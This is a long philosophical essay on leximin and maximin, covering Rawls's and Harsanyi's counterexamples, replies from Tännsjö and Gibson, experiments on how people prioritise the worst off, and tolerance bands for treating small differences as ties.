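Correlation between the errors in the two estimates doesn't help much in detecting a small gap unless it is very high. The chooser can confirm an exact tie only if the errors are identical, and can count on that only when the worst outcome of both options is the same event with the same consequences.

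The farmer's crops A and C were both worth 5 in a drought. If the farmer estimated each crop's drought harvest separately, some errors affect both values, such as a mistake about how dry a drought would be. Other errors affect only one, since one crop may tolerate dry soil better than expected, so the tie is an accident of the estimates. But if both values are 5 because an insurer pays the same fixed sum whenever a crop fails, a mistake about what that sum is worth changes both values equally, and the farmer can safely go on to the second rank.

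Exact ties are common when a scale has a lowest possible score. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) compares search and recommendation systems by the queries or users they serve worst. In one 2021 contest for search systems, 83% of the entries tied on their worst score. Diaz explains that most systems score zero somewhere, either because they all fail in different ways or because every system fails on some of the same queries. Systems that fail on the same query share a worst case, but systems that fail on different queries tie only because the scale stops at zero. A finer score that separated bad failures from worse ones could break that second kind of tie. In a 2006 contest on legal documents, all 34 entries tied on their worst score, but leximin broke every tie. Its ranking doesn't show how small the deciding differences were, or whether a different sample of queries would have reversed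 them.

When two options share a worst outcome, it is safer to value it once and enter the same number in both lists. If two teams assess the options separately, each will produce its own figure for the same catastrophe, and leximin will rank the options by that discrepancy. When the worst outcomes are different events, it is better to estimate the difference between them directly than to subtract separate estimates, because uncertainty about what they have in common then doesn't affect the result.

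## How to judge whether a small difference should decide: the counterexamples and the replies

Even when its numbers pass every check, a leximin verdict can let a tiny difference outweigh a large one. Whether to accept such a verdict is a question about values, and critics have tried to settle it with examples in which accepting it looks absurd. Most of these examples target maximin or the difference principle, but they also count against leximin because it agrees with maximin whenever the worst outcomes differ.

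### A billion dollars against a penny

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) raised the objection against the difference principle and tried to answer it. The principle permits extreme inequality if the worst off gain anything from it, and forbids similar inequality if they lose anything. Rawls admitted that this looks extraordinary, since a penny more or less for the worst off could decide whether the better off may have another billion dollars.

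In dollars, the exchange rate is 100 billion to one. The rate in welfare is lower, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone rich. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare, another billion dollars adds one doubling for someone who already has a billion, while a penny adds about 0.000014 of a doubling for someone with $1,000. The exchange rate in welfare is then about 69,000 to one, which is still enormous.

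Rawls compared the penny case with a difficulty for maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The difficulty involves a series of choices, one for each positive whole number n, each with two options and two possible circumstances. The first option is worth 0 in the first circumstance and n in the second. The second option is worth 1/n in the first circumstance and 1 in the second.

| n | First option | Second option | Gap | Forgone difference | Exchange rate |
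|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0, 10 | 0.1, 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 0, 100 | 0.01, 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0, 1,000 | 0.001, 1 | 0.001 | 999 | 999,000 |

Maximin and leximin always pick the second option. At n = 100, this means giving up 99 points to gain a hundredth of a point. Rawls allowed that the second option may be reasonable when n is small, but thought that at some point as n grows, it must be irrational not to take the first. The objection succeeds if there is such a point, even if the critic doesn't say where it is, so a defender of the rule has to hold that there is none.

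The exchange rate, which is n(n − 1) in this series, also shows how pessimistic someone would have to be to agree with the rule on grounds of expected value. If the bad circumstance has probability p, the second option has the higher expected value only when

p / (1 − p) > n(n − 1).

So the odds of the bad circumstance have to exceed the exchange rate. At n = 100, the bad circumstance would have to be more than 9,900 times as likely as the good one, a probability of about 99.99%. Harsanyi made this point more generally. He argued that people who follow maximin behave as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so, whether or not they think in probabilities. A defender can reply that a cautious choice expresses no belief about probabilities. That seems right, but the calculation is still useful, because someone who can't put a figure on the bad circumstance may be quite sure that it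 isn't ten thousand times as likely as the good one.

### Cases from medicine and education

Harsanyi's first counterexample to the difference principle involves two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while Patient B has terminal cancer and would live several months longer with the drug. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle requires giving the drug to B because B is obviously less fortunate, while utilitarianism and common sense support giving it to A because it would help A much more.

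Leximin doesn't clearly support the verdict Harsanyi expects. Suppose we count only the months of life each patient has left. If B gets the drug, A has 0 and B has perhaps 6. If A gets it, B has 0 and A has perhaps 480. The untreated patient dies of pneumonia either way, so the worst-off positions tie at 0. The treated patient's months then break the tie, and leximin favors giving A the drug.

Harsanyi's verdict depends on a measure on which B would be worse off even if A died now, such as good years over a whole life. Suppose A has had 40 good years and B 39. Treating B produces the list 39.5, 40, and treating A produces 39, 80. On this measure, leximin requires treating B, which gives up 40 good years for A to gain half a year for B, an exchange rate of 80. The case is a counterexample on this measure but not on the other, so anyone who uses the case has to say what the values measure.

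The education case is harder to answer. A society has met two people's material needs and has some indivisible resources left over. It can teach higher mathematics to A, who has exceptional ability and longs to learn it, or it can pay for remedial training for B, who has a severe intellectual disability. The training would achieve very little for B, who might learn to tie shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. B is worse off whichever option the society picks, so the difference principle requires the training. Harsanyi then extends the case to a large society, where a treatment would slightly improve one disabled person's condition but cost so much that some of the most gifted people would get no higher education. The principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

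Arrow had already described a case involving a whole society. Some medical procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require these procedures as long as nobody else ended up worse off than the patients. This case is less clear than Rawls's sequence, where the gains and losses are given in numbers, because many people think that keeping someone alive is never a small benefit.

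Harsanyi quotes Rawls's warning that a counterexample may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, which we already knew, and that what matters is which available theory is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi accepts this for minor details. But he replies that these examples concern the theory's most basic principle, and that we can compare two theories by their practical conclusions only in cases where they disagree.

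*Setting Health-Care Priorities* (2022), one of the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's two replies to critics of his book of the same title, describes a method for choosing between theories. We construct a case in which the theories conflict, consult our considered intuitions, and provisionally adopt the theory that best explains them. An intuition counts only if we still trust it after learning where it came from. Some fail this test because they come from indoctrination, or from quick thinking that works in daily life but misleads us in a thought experiment.

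The education case may fail this test, because a reader may underrate what a small improvement means to somebody with a severe disability. Rawls's sequence avoids this problem because it contains no people to misjudge. Tännsjö adds that other people's disagreement is a reason to think again but not evidence against one's own belief. If he is right, that limits what surveys of such judgements can settle.

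### Do the prospects of rich and poor rise together?

Rawls replies that the penny case could never arise. Social justice, he argues, is not a matter of handing out arbitrary amounts of something to given individuals. The difference principle works alongside equal liberty and open access to positions, and in a society with both, Rawls expected the prospects of the worst off to improve continuously as those of the better off rise. Higher rewards cover the cost of training and encourage better work, which benefits everybody. As more people acquire skills and opportunities widen, large inequalities tend to shrink.

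Arrow thought the reply that everyone's satisfaction rises and falls together was clearly false. A government can cut both income tax for the highest earners and welfare payments, which helps the rich and hurts the poor. Even perfect equality of opportunity would leave inequalities due to luck and to biological and cultural inheritance, and once those exist, people's interests can conflict. Arrow also noted that if the reply were true, maximin and adding up utilities would recommend the same policies, so there would be little reason to argue about which is right.

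Rawls did say that the worst off benefit from the gains of the better off only up to a certain point, and near that point high exchange rates are unavoidable. Suppose a society has two people, and when the better-off one has r, the other has 40 − (r − 50)²/100. The worse-off person's value peaks at 40 when r is 50, so maximin picks r = 50. If the alternative is r = 60, the better-off person gives up 10 points to save the other 1, an exchange rate of 10. If it is r = 51, the better-off person gives up 1 point to save the other 0.01, a rate of 100. If it is r = 50.1, the better-off person gives up 0.1 to save the other 0.0001, a rate of 1,000. The rate grows without limit as the alternative approaches 50, because the curve is flat at its peak. But the amount given up shrinks as the rate climbs, so the better-off person never gives up a large amount to save the other a tiny one. On a curve like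 this, Rawls's reply is fairly good.

*Would Helping the Poor Benefit Everybody?* (Chung 2022) summarises a 2022 article in which the political philosopher Hun Chung studied curves with two peaks. Rawls relied on two properties of a just society. In a chain-connected society, whatever improves the position of the least advantaged group improves everyone else's too. In a close-knit one, no group's position can change without changing the others'. Chung draws curves for societies that have both properties but still don't behave as Rawls expected. In one, the least advantaged group becomes worse off for part of the way from equality to its best point. In another, that group does equally well at two separate peaks, and the other groups do better at the later one. The difference principle permits either peak, even though moving to the later one would harm nobody.

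Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the later peak, but only if the tie is exact. Suppose the least advantaged group has 20 at both peaks, while the other two groups have 25 and 40 at the earlier peak and 30 and 80 at the later one. If the least advantaged group's value at the later peak drops to 19.999, leximin switches to the earlier peak. The other two groups together lose 45 points so that the least advantaged group can gain 0.001, a loss 45,000 times the gain. The society is still chain-connected and close-knit. Chung lists among the defects of the lexical version that it fails to treat very similar cases alike. It also doesn't guarantee that everyone gains at each step.

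The two peaks could be two different economic systems, each adjusted to do the best it can for the poor. Rawls's theory is meant for choosing between whole systems, and the reply doesn't rule out that the best version of one could leave the worst off just a penny better off than the best version of the other.

Rawls also defended appealing to facts in reply to objections, provided the factual assumptions are sound. For example, when someone objects that utilitarianism could justify slavery, utilitarians reply that slavery would not produce the most happiness in the real world. But in the same discussion Rawls recommends building our convictions about liberty directly into first principles, because the utilitarians' assumptions may be doubtful. A critic of leximin can say the same about the assumption that prospects rise together. If we are convinced that a penny should not outweigh a billion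 dollars, it would be safer to adopt a principle that implies this.

### Is maximin only for large institutions?

In the 1974 article, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, Rawls answered the medical and educational cases differently. He said that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't apply to how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". The doctor's choice becomes a national policy question if we ask whether a country should give scarce medical care to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. That policy affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi also asked whether Rawls believed that the basic principles of morality change above some number of people, and if so, what determined that number.

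Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, explains that Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, meaning the way its major institutions assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. Rawls thought it was a mistake to require every transaction to be just in isolation. The question about numbers misses his point because he was distinguishing rules from the decisions people make under them, and even a small country has a basic structure.

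Still, the enlarged examples concern rules. Gibson finds it unclear whether a health system belongs to the basic structure, since scholars disagree about whether the test is profound and pervasive effects or the coercive power of law. If the test is effects, a policy that impoverished nearly everyone would surely qualify, so this reply doesn't rule out Arrow's case. It also doesn't help anyone who wants to use leximin to rank particular options, because it amounts to advice not to use the rule that way.

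### Do the worst off have a claim that sums cannot override?

Another defence accepts the verdicts and denies that they are absurd. It starts from the separateness of persons, the idea that each person has only their own life to live. In *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, the earlier of the two replies to critics, Tännsjö (2021) takes this to mean that a gain can make up for a loss within one life, but no gain to one person, however large, can make up for a loss to another. Combined with the claim that we should make the worst-off person as well off as possible, this gives what Tännsjö calls the maximin/leximin theory. Tännsjö considers the theory defensible but not true, and prefers utilitarianism.

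A defender of leximin can answer Harsanyi's cases by appealing to the separateness of persons or by limiting the theory to large institutions, but can't comfortably do both. If the reason for putting the worst off first is that each person has one life, it applies at a hospital bedside as much as in a constitution. Tännsjö accepts this and applies the theory to individual cases. Gibson quotes the passage and disputes it as an account of Rawls.

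The argument also needs its second premise, because separateness alone doesn't lead to maximin or leximin, as Gibson points out and Tännsjö agrees. If no gain to one person can make up for a loss to another, then A's education can't make up for B's lost shoelaces, just as B's shoelaces can't make up for A's lost education. On Tännsjö's reading, the philosopher Robert Nozick also starts from separateness but concludes that well-being can't be compared between people. If that were so, we couldn't even identify the worst off.

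Harsanyi found the same symmetry in Rawls's appeal to Kant. As Harsanyi reports it, Rawls held that if we favour A because A would benefit more, we treat B merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that treating somebody merely as a means naturally refers to using their body, abilities or perhaps property, whereas B has lost only the use of resources to which B had no prior right. He added that if passing over B's minor need did treat B as a means, passing over A's very important need would treat A as a means even more.

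Several of the counterexamples also don't involve adding benefits across people. In Harsanyi's two-person education case, A's large loss is weighed against another person's trivial gain. Someone who refuses to add benefits across people can still compare the two and side with A. Tännsjö discusses a similar view, on which a person may reject a principle if their complaint is greater than anyone else's. The strength of a complaint depends on how badly off the person is and how much they would lose under the principle. Tännsjö thinks such tests are too vague to give definite answers, but they show that we can respect the separateness of persons and still take the size of a loss into account. The objection to adding applies only to cases like Harsanyi's larger one, where many people's losses are combined and weighed against one person's gain.

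Near ties above the bottom rank are even harder to defend this way. Gibson illustrates the maximin/leximin theory with three people who could have (6, 6, 2) or (55, 5, 2). Leximin ranks the first option higher because the second-worst-off person has 6 instead of 5, even though the best-off person would have 49 more under the second option. The worst-off person has 2 either way, so any special claim that person has cannot justify the ranking. A defender of leximin has to argue that the second-worst-off person has the same absolute priority over the best off as the worst off has over everybody.

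The usual reason for looking past the bottom rank doesn't establish that a small difference at the next rank should decide. In discussing Rawls, Gibson takes up an argument from the philosopher G. A. Cohen about a move from (5, 8) to (5, 10), which we might endorse simply because it is good for someone and bad for nobody. The same reason would justify breaking many ties, but it doesn't help us choose between (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2), where each option is better than the other for someone.

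Gibson thinks Rawls had a better argument, based on reciprocity. Everyone's well-being depends on social cooperation, so its terms should be acceptable to everyone, including those who end up with least. This gives the better off a reason to accept less than they might have had. But the argument is about how to divide what people produce together, and Gibson denies that it yields a formula for ranking any two lists of numbers. Defending the difference principle this way would therefore not defend leximin as a general rule.

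### From people to possible outcomes

All three replies concern people in a society, so Rawls's warning against confusing distribution with uncertainty applies to each of them.

The claim that prospects rise together depends on training and incentives, which connect one person's income to another's. Nothing comparable connects a crop's value in a drought with its value in a good season. An option's values in different outcomes may be linked for physical or financial reasons, but a chooser would have to show that case by case. The restriction to the basic structure doesn't carry over to choice under ignorance either. A government may be choosing for a whole society, but the possible outcomes of its choice are not positions that different citizens occupy at the same time.

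The separateness of persons doesn't apply directly when one person bears all the outcomes. Tännsjö's version allows gains to compensate for losses within a life. A farmer who takes a risk and is ruined by drought isn't quite compensated in this way, because the farmer doesn't also get the good season's harvest. But the same farmer would have enjoyed that harvest, so nobody has been sacrificed for anybody else.

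When the chooser acts for other people, they may have complaints once the result is known. In Rawls's choice between (0, 100) and (0.01, 1), they could have been 0.01 better off if the chooser takes the first option and the bad circumstance occurs, and 99 better off if the chooser takes the second and the good circumstance occurs. Savage's minimax regret rule minimizes the largest possible complaint, so it selects the first option. An argument from complaints, carried over to outcomes, therefore goes against leximin here.

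The sequence was about uncertain choice from the start, so it does not need to be adapted. Rawls answered the penny case by appealing to how societies work, which has no bearing on the sequence. His relevant answer comes elsewhere in the same discussion, where he concedes that maximin is not, in general, a suitable guide under uncertainty and describes the special situations that suit it.

### When avoiding the worst is worth its price

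Rawls took three conditions for using maximin from the economist William Fellner. The chooser must have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities. The chooser must care little or nothing about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. And the rejected options must have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. Maximin is most plausible when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Otherwise Rawls regarded it as a rule of thumb with no general authority.

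Rawls illustrates maximin with three decisions whose outcomes in three circumstances, in hundreds of dollars, are (−7, 8, 12), (−8, 7, 14) and (5, 6, 8). Maximin selects the last, which guarantees a gain of at least $500, while the others risk losing $700 or $800. The deciding difference is large. The worst outcome of (5, 6, 8) is 12 better than that of (−7, 8, 12), and its other two outcomes are worse by a total of 6, so the exchange rate is 0.5. If the circumstances are equally probable, (5, 6, 8) also has the highest average, about 6.3 against 4.3 for each of the others. The example fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives sensible advice only where maximising expected utility would do about as well.

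The conditions exclude hypersensitive cases almost by definition. If the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the forgone difference is small, provided the values measure what the chooser cares about. If the rejected option could end in something unacceptable and the chosen one could not, the gap is large. When both conditions hold, the exchange rate is therefore low. At n = 100 in the sequence, by contrast, the guaranteed minimum is 0.01 and the rejected option risks 0. If 0 is intolerable, 0.01 is hardly better, and a chooser who didn't care about gains above 0.01 would not have valued an outcome at 100.

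Rawls's own tables can obscure this because their entries are money, not utility. A person may care little about a difference of thousands of dollars. Once we replace the dollars with outcome values, the difference shrinks and the apparent conflict disappears.

The conditions fail in another way when two options share a catastrophic worst outcome, as racing and pausing AI might. The guaranteed minimum is then the catastrophe, so the chooser cares a great deal about doing better, and every option carries the unacceptable risk. Maximin ranks the two options equally, and Rawls's case for it doesn't support leximin's next step, which is to compare their second-worst outcomes. A chooser could set the shared catastrophe aside and apply the conditions to what remains, asking whether one option's second-worst outcome is unacceptable while the other's is tolerable. If the two are nearly equal, the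 answer will be no.

Lawyers and economists who write about regulating new technologies have turned these ideas into two questions that a chooser can answer without probabilities. The first is how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and the second is what we would lose by avoiding that worst case. Suppose one option could turn out at 10 or −5, and another at 15 or −6. Maximin and leximin pick the first, because −5 is better than −6. That choice looks poor if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. It looks wise if the difference between −5 and −6 is the difference between life and death, though −6 is then a poor measure of how bad death is.

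Only the second option's worst value changes in the table below. The first option has the higher expected value when the probability of the bad circumstance is above the figure in the last column.

| Second option's worst value | Gap | Forgone difference | Exchange rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 | about 98% |
| −6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | about 83% |
| −60 | 55 | 5 | about 0.09 | about 8% |

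A chooser can often use the last column without knowing the exact probability. If the bad circumstance is anywhere between 10% and 50% likely, the first option is better in the bottom row and worse in the other two. With more than two circumstances, or when each option has a different worst circumstance, a single percentage is not enough, but it still makes sense to compare the gap with the forgone difference.

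A defender may object that real ignorance rules out even a range. In that case, the top row is a choice between risking a loss of 0.1 and risking a loss of 5, and we don't know which loss is more likely. That ignorance favors neither option, so the only information left is the sizes of the losses, which leximin ignores. When the worst cases are nearly equal and one option has a far better best case, it seems more reasonable to let the best case decide.

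The answer to the second question can also depend on what other choices lie ahead. A government might face twenty possibly catastrophic hazards, all with unknown probabilities. If it spends heavily to slightly improve the worst case of the first, it may have nothing left for the other nineteen, or for lesser harms that it knows are likely.

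## What people choose when the gain to the worst off is small

The objection to leximin assumes that most people would reject it when the worst off gain very little and others lose a lot. Economists and psychologists have tested this by giving students and online workers such choices. Most participants gave the worst off considerable priority, but many stopped doing so as others' losses grew.

### Helping one person or educating more and more children

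The closest test of the objection is a questionnaire in which the benefit to the worst-off person stays fixed while the loss to others grows. *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time* (Gaertner 2011) reports the answers that 418 economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück in Germany gave between 1989 and 2003. The students read about a small society that could spend a sum of money either on helping a disabled person or on educating an intelligent child. With the help, the disabled person would learn some very basic things and no longer depend entirely on others in certain areas of daily life. She would be worse off than the child either way. The students then chose again, supposing that the same money could educate two children, then three, then four.

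The choice resembles Harsanyi's education case, though the disabled person gains more here. Maximin and leximin require helping her in all four versions. The table shows the percentage of students who chose to help her, calculated from the answer patterns Gaertner reports.

| Year | Students | One child | Two children | Three children | Four children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 65 | 92% | 85% | 77% | 72% |
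| 1990 | 93 | 90% | 82% | 68% | 59% |
| 2002 | 80 | 88% | 63% | 44% | 41% |
| 2003 | 99 | 86% | 61% | 39% | 33% |

In every year, nearly everyone sided with the disabled person when there was only one child to educate. By 2003, more than half of the students started on her side but switched as the number of children grew.

Going from one child to four makes the forgone benefit, and so the exchange rate, roughly four times as large. We don't know the starting rate, because the students learned only the order of the positions and not how far apart they were. Some may have thought that the disabled person gained more than a single child would. A student who still helps her rather than educate four children might not do so if there were forty. The percentages in the last column are therefore upper limits on how many of these students would give the worst off unlimited priority.

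The decline over time remained after Gaertner controlled for age, sex, job experience and family background. One explanation Gaertner offers is that students had come to value education more, because German universities were short of money and German schools had done poorly in international comparisons. If so, the later students may have cared just as much about the worst off but thought the children had more to lose.

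A second scenario concerned a poor country that had just got rid of a dictatorship. A group of banks offered it a large loan on condition that workers had no right to strike or to choose their occupation. The loan would harm the workers and benefit large firms, and in later versions it also benefited small businesses, civil servants and pensioners. The share of students who sided with the workers in every version fell from 74% in 1989 to 36% in 2003. These answers are harder to interpret, because a student might refuse the loan to protect basic rights rather than because the workers were worst off.

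In *Equity, Responsibility and the Cultural Dimension*, Gaertner and Schwettmann (2007) compared answers from German, Austrian and Slovenian universities over fifteen years. The answers varied with the cultural environment but converged somewhat over time.

### Groups that chose a guaranteed minimum

Experiments in which people chose a principle for distributing income found almost no support for maximin. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports 98 sessions with groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic design, five students discussed how income should be distributed, knowing that each would be randomly assigned to one of five income classes. They could choose to maximise the lowest income (maximin), to maximise the average, or to maximise the average subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the difference between richest and poorest.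 They could also propose other principles. They had to agree unanimously for their chosen principle to determine their payments.

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average, and about 78% chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, or floor.

In one practice problem, the five classes earned $15,000, $16,000, $19,000, $20,000 and $21,000 under one distribution, and $14,000, $16,000, $21,000, $24,000 and $31,000 under another. Maximin ranks the first higher because the lowest class gets $1,000 more, although the other classes get $16,000 less in total, or $16 less for each extra $1 the lowest class gets. A group that wanted the highest average with a floor of $14,000 would pick the second, assuming the classes are equally large.

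Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who had predicted this preference for a floor. Hare argued that people want insurance against calamity, which is different from wanting the highest possible minimum. In a society where even the poorest live acceptably, people who think this way would accept a small loss to the poorest in exchange for a very large gain to people who are better off, a trade that maximin forbids.

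The recorded discussions suggest that hypersensitivity was not the only reason for rejecting maximin. Many students worried that a high minimum would discourage work. This is a weak objection to maximin, because if people work less, there is less to share and the lowest income may fall too, which maximin takes into account. The groups also chose a principle before they knew which distributions it would apply to, so they never had to decide whether a particular small gain was worth a particular large loss.

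The floors the groups chose still gave the poorest a great deal of protection. In North America they averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300, slightly above the experiment's $10,000 poverty line, and in Poland they averaged about $19,700. Most groups wanted to give the poorest priority only up to a certain income.

The stakes were small. In the individual choices before the group discussion, students received $1 for every $10,000 of income, so a difference of $1,000 was worth ten cents. To focus attention on the worst outcomes, Frohlich and Oppenheimer lowered the bottom incomes in some sessions, and in others gave students $40 and had them choose how to distribute losses from it. But no laboratory can subject people to a lifetime of poverty, so we can learn little from the experiments about choices in which the worst outcome is intolerable.

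### Why another experiment favoured maximin

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) found much more support for maximin in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*. They recruited 33 to 36 online workers in the United States for each of five versions of the task. In the basic version, participants imagined that they managed a hotel and had to serve one drink to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and participants worked through 20 such tables.

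The researchers compared four possible aims: maximising the lower enjoyment (maximin), maximising the total, maximising the higher enjoyment, and making the two guests' enjoyment as equal as possible. They pooled the answers within each version and fitted a weight for each aim, with the weights adding up to 1. Maximin received all the weight in four of the five versions, whether the manager was a human or a robot and whether the guests were friends or strangers. In the fifth version, participants were told that they were one of the guests but not which one, and maximin received a weight of 0.52 and the total 0.48.

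These results don't show that people would protect the worse-off guest however much the other guest lost, because the numbers in the tables were small. In one table, the drink that was best for the worse-off guest gave the two guests 5 and 8, while the drink with the highest total gave them 4 and 11. Choosing the first drink took only 3 points from the better-off guest for the 1 point the worse-off guest gained, an exchange rate of 3. All the values were positive and no drink's total was above 16, so with whole numbers the rate could not exceed 13. In four of the tables, every drink had the same total, so helping the worse-off guest by one point took exactly one point from the other guest.

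Someone who counted each point for the worse-off guest as worth 14 points for the other would therefore have made the same choices as a strict follower of maximin, but would still reject Rawls's verdict on the penny and the billion dollars. Gates and colleagues note that maximin and maximizing the total often led to similar choices in their task, and that Harsanyi did not object to maximin in such cases.

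### Varying the size of the gain

Two experiments in East Asia varied how much the worst-off person stood to gain. Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, asked 36 students at the University of Tokyo to make 48 choices about how to divide money among three strangers. One option always had a higher total, and the other had a higher minimum and less inequality. Students chose the option with the higher minimum more often. The computer also tracked their mouse movements, and the difference in the minimum began to influence these after about half a second, earlier than the difference in inequality did.

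The researchers compared two ways of explaining the choices. In the one they expected to fit better, people choose according to a weighted average of the lowest payment and the total. If the weight on the lowest payment is 0.9, for example, a person will give up at most 9 yen of the total for each yen the poorest person gains. Any weight below 1 sets a limit of this kind, whereas maximin has none.

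Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the limit more directly in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, using pain instead of money. Their 68 participants in South Korea decided whether one person or a group of three or four should undergo a painful test with ice-cold water. The single person would endure it for at least as long as each group member would, but no longer than the group's total time. The times ranged from 30 to 180 seconds. Participants believed that one of their decisions might be carried out, but nobody was harmed.

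On average, participants protected the single person in 59% of the choices. They did so more often as that person's pain increased, and less often as the group's size or total pain increased. An explanation based only on the worst-off person's pain predicted the choices much less accurately than one that also gave some weight to total pain.

In the best-fitting equation, the typical participant gave a weight of 0.95 to how much more pain the single person would suffer than each group member, and 0.05 to the extra total pain. But the equation first subtracts about 10 seconds from the single person's extra pain, as an amount that seems acceptable for one person to bear. Together, these figures determine how much extra total pain the typical participant would accept to protect the single person.

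| Single person's extra pain | Most extra total pain accepted to prevent it |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | none |
| 20 seconds | about 190 seconds |
| 30 seconds | about 380 seconds |

Leximin would protect the single person in every row, whatever the total pain. The typical participant gave the worst-off person strong but limited priority, ignoring a difference of 10 seconds and, above that, accepting about 19 seconds of extra total pain to spare that person each further second. The size of the difference that participants ignored varied widely, so these figures describe an average, not a shared standard.

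### Paying attention to the worst off without giving them absolute priority

People can give priority to the worst off and still refuse to help them when others would lose too much. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes a 2016 study by Kameda and colleagues in which participants divided payments among three other people and also chose lotteries for themselves. Even those who didn't follow maximin tended to look closely at the lowest payment in both tasks. In an experiment on income distribution by Michelbach and colleagues, people usually weighed several principles at once, though a considerable minority ranked them in a way that fitted maximin.

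The experiments conflict less than they appear to. People who give the worst off strong priority and people who give them absolute priority choose alike when helping the worst off takes little from others, as in the drinks task, but differently when it takes more, as in Gaertner's questionnaire. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups were choosing a general rule, and a guaranteed minimum could give them most of the protection they wanted without everything else that maximin requires.

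In the study by Kameda and colleagues, participants who chose maximin for others often picked for themselves the lottery whose worst possible result was best, while those who favoured the largest total preferred riskier lotteries with higher returns. Attitudes to distribution and to risk therefore seem to be connected, which bears on whether these findings apply to one person's uncertain choices. The connection does not answer Rawls's warning against confusing the two, because people can treat two questions alike even if the right answers differ.

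### What these findings can and can't settle

The experiments support the critics' claim that many people limit what they would sacrifice for the worst off. They don't show how many would reject leximin's most extreme verdicts, because none of them tested a trade-off nearly as lopsided as those in Rawls's examples. The drinks task doesn't support giving the worst off unlimited priority. But critics can't assume that everyone would abandon the worst off if the sacrifice were large enough, because about a third of Gaertner's students in 2003 still hadn't.

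People's answers also depend on what the numbers represent. Gaertner describes earlier experiments by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, who asked students to divide goods justly between two people. Each version used the same numbers for the value of the goods to each person but explained them differently. Most students chose in line with maximin when the numbers reflected needs, but when they reflected tastes, the most common choice was the division with the highest total. Leximin treats these cases alike, but a judgement about a disabled person's needs may not carry over to another choice with the same numbers.

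Even if everyone agreed on a rule, it could still be wrong. The share of Osnabrück students who never abandoned the disabled person fell from 72% to 32% in fourteen years, and it would be odd to conclude that her claim had weakened. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that near-consensus alone gives a principle no ethical standing. They think agreement counts only if people reason impartially, so they had students choose without knowing their future income. They also checked that students' backgrounds did not predict what their groups chose. But a student who might end up in any income class has a personal reason to limit the risk of a low payment, so the choice may reflect attitudes to risk as much as views about justice.

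Public opinion matters more directly when a government has to carry out a policy, because a rule that most people reject may be impossible to sustain even if it is right. Gaertner cites the economist Erik Schokkaert's argument that economists who want to influence political decisions must consider what citizens think is fair.

None of these experiments tested the case in which leximin differs most from maximin, where the worst outcomes tie and a slight difference between the second-worst outcomes outweighs a large difference between better ones. The drinks task included tables in which the worse-off guest did equally well with every drink, but there were only two guests, so leximin picks the drink the other guest enjoys most. Testing this case requires at least three people or three possible outcomes, and a difference between the second-worst outcomes small enough that participants might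 reasonably ignore it.

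## How to treat small differences as ties, and what that costs

The most direct fix is to ignore differences that are too small to matter. The chooser picks a tolerance t and compares the sorted lists from the worst rank up, as before, but stops only at a rank where the values differ by more than t, and chooses the option with the higher value there. If no difference exceeds t, the options tie, and the chooser can break the tie with exact leximin or the average.

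With a band of 1, X = (0, 10, 1000) beats Y = (0, 11, 12). The second-worst values differ by 1, which is within the band, so the third rank decides. A difference of a billionth of a point at the worst rank would also count as a tie. But if X's second-worst value falls from 10 to 9.99, the gap becomes 1.01 and Y wins, even though X is 988 points higher at the third rank. A band sets a minimum size for the deciding gap, but it doesn't limit how large a loss at higher ranks that gap can outweigh.

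### How wide should the band be?

One reason to use a band is that the estimates are unreliable. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) imagines an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imperfect. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by 3 points or less, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. The width of the band should depend on the size of the errors. If two estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, someone using a band of about 28 points would mistake an exact tie for a real difference only 5% of the time, but would overlook a real gap of 20 points about 70% of the time.

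The other reason is that a real difference may be too small to care about. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that someone who regards differences below 0.05 as insignificant might reasonably prefer utilities of 0 and 1 to utilities of 0.01 and 0.01. The people affected are probably the best judges of which differences are insignificant, but they may disagree with each other, as the participants in the South Korean pain experiment did about how many seconds to ignore.

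Only the second kind of band answers the objection about small differences. The first kind narrows as evidence improves and disappears when evidence is perfect, so a thousandth of a point could then decide the choice again. Someone with both reasons for using a band can use the wider one.

A wide band can ignore a large total loss, because small losses add up. Suppose 1,000 people have 50 each and one person has 100. A policy would take 1 from each of the thousand and give 2 to the best-off person. With a band of 1, each loss is too small to count but the gain is not, so the policy wins. It would lose under exact leximin or a comparison of totals. For a single chooser with a handful of outcomes, this is less of a danger, because the ignored losses can't exceed the band times the number of ranks below the deciding one.

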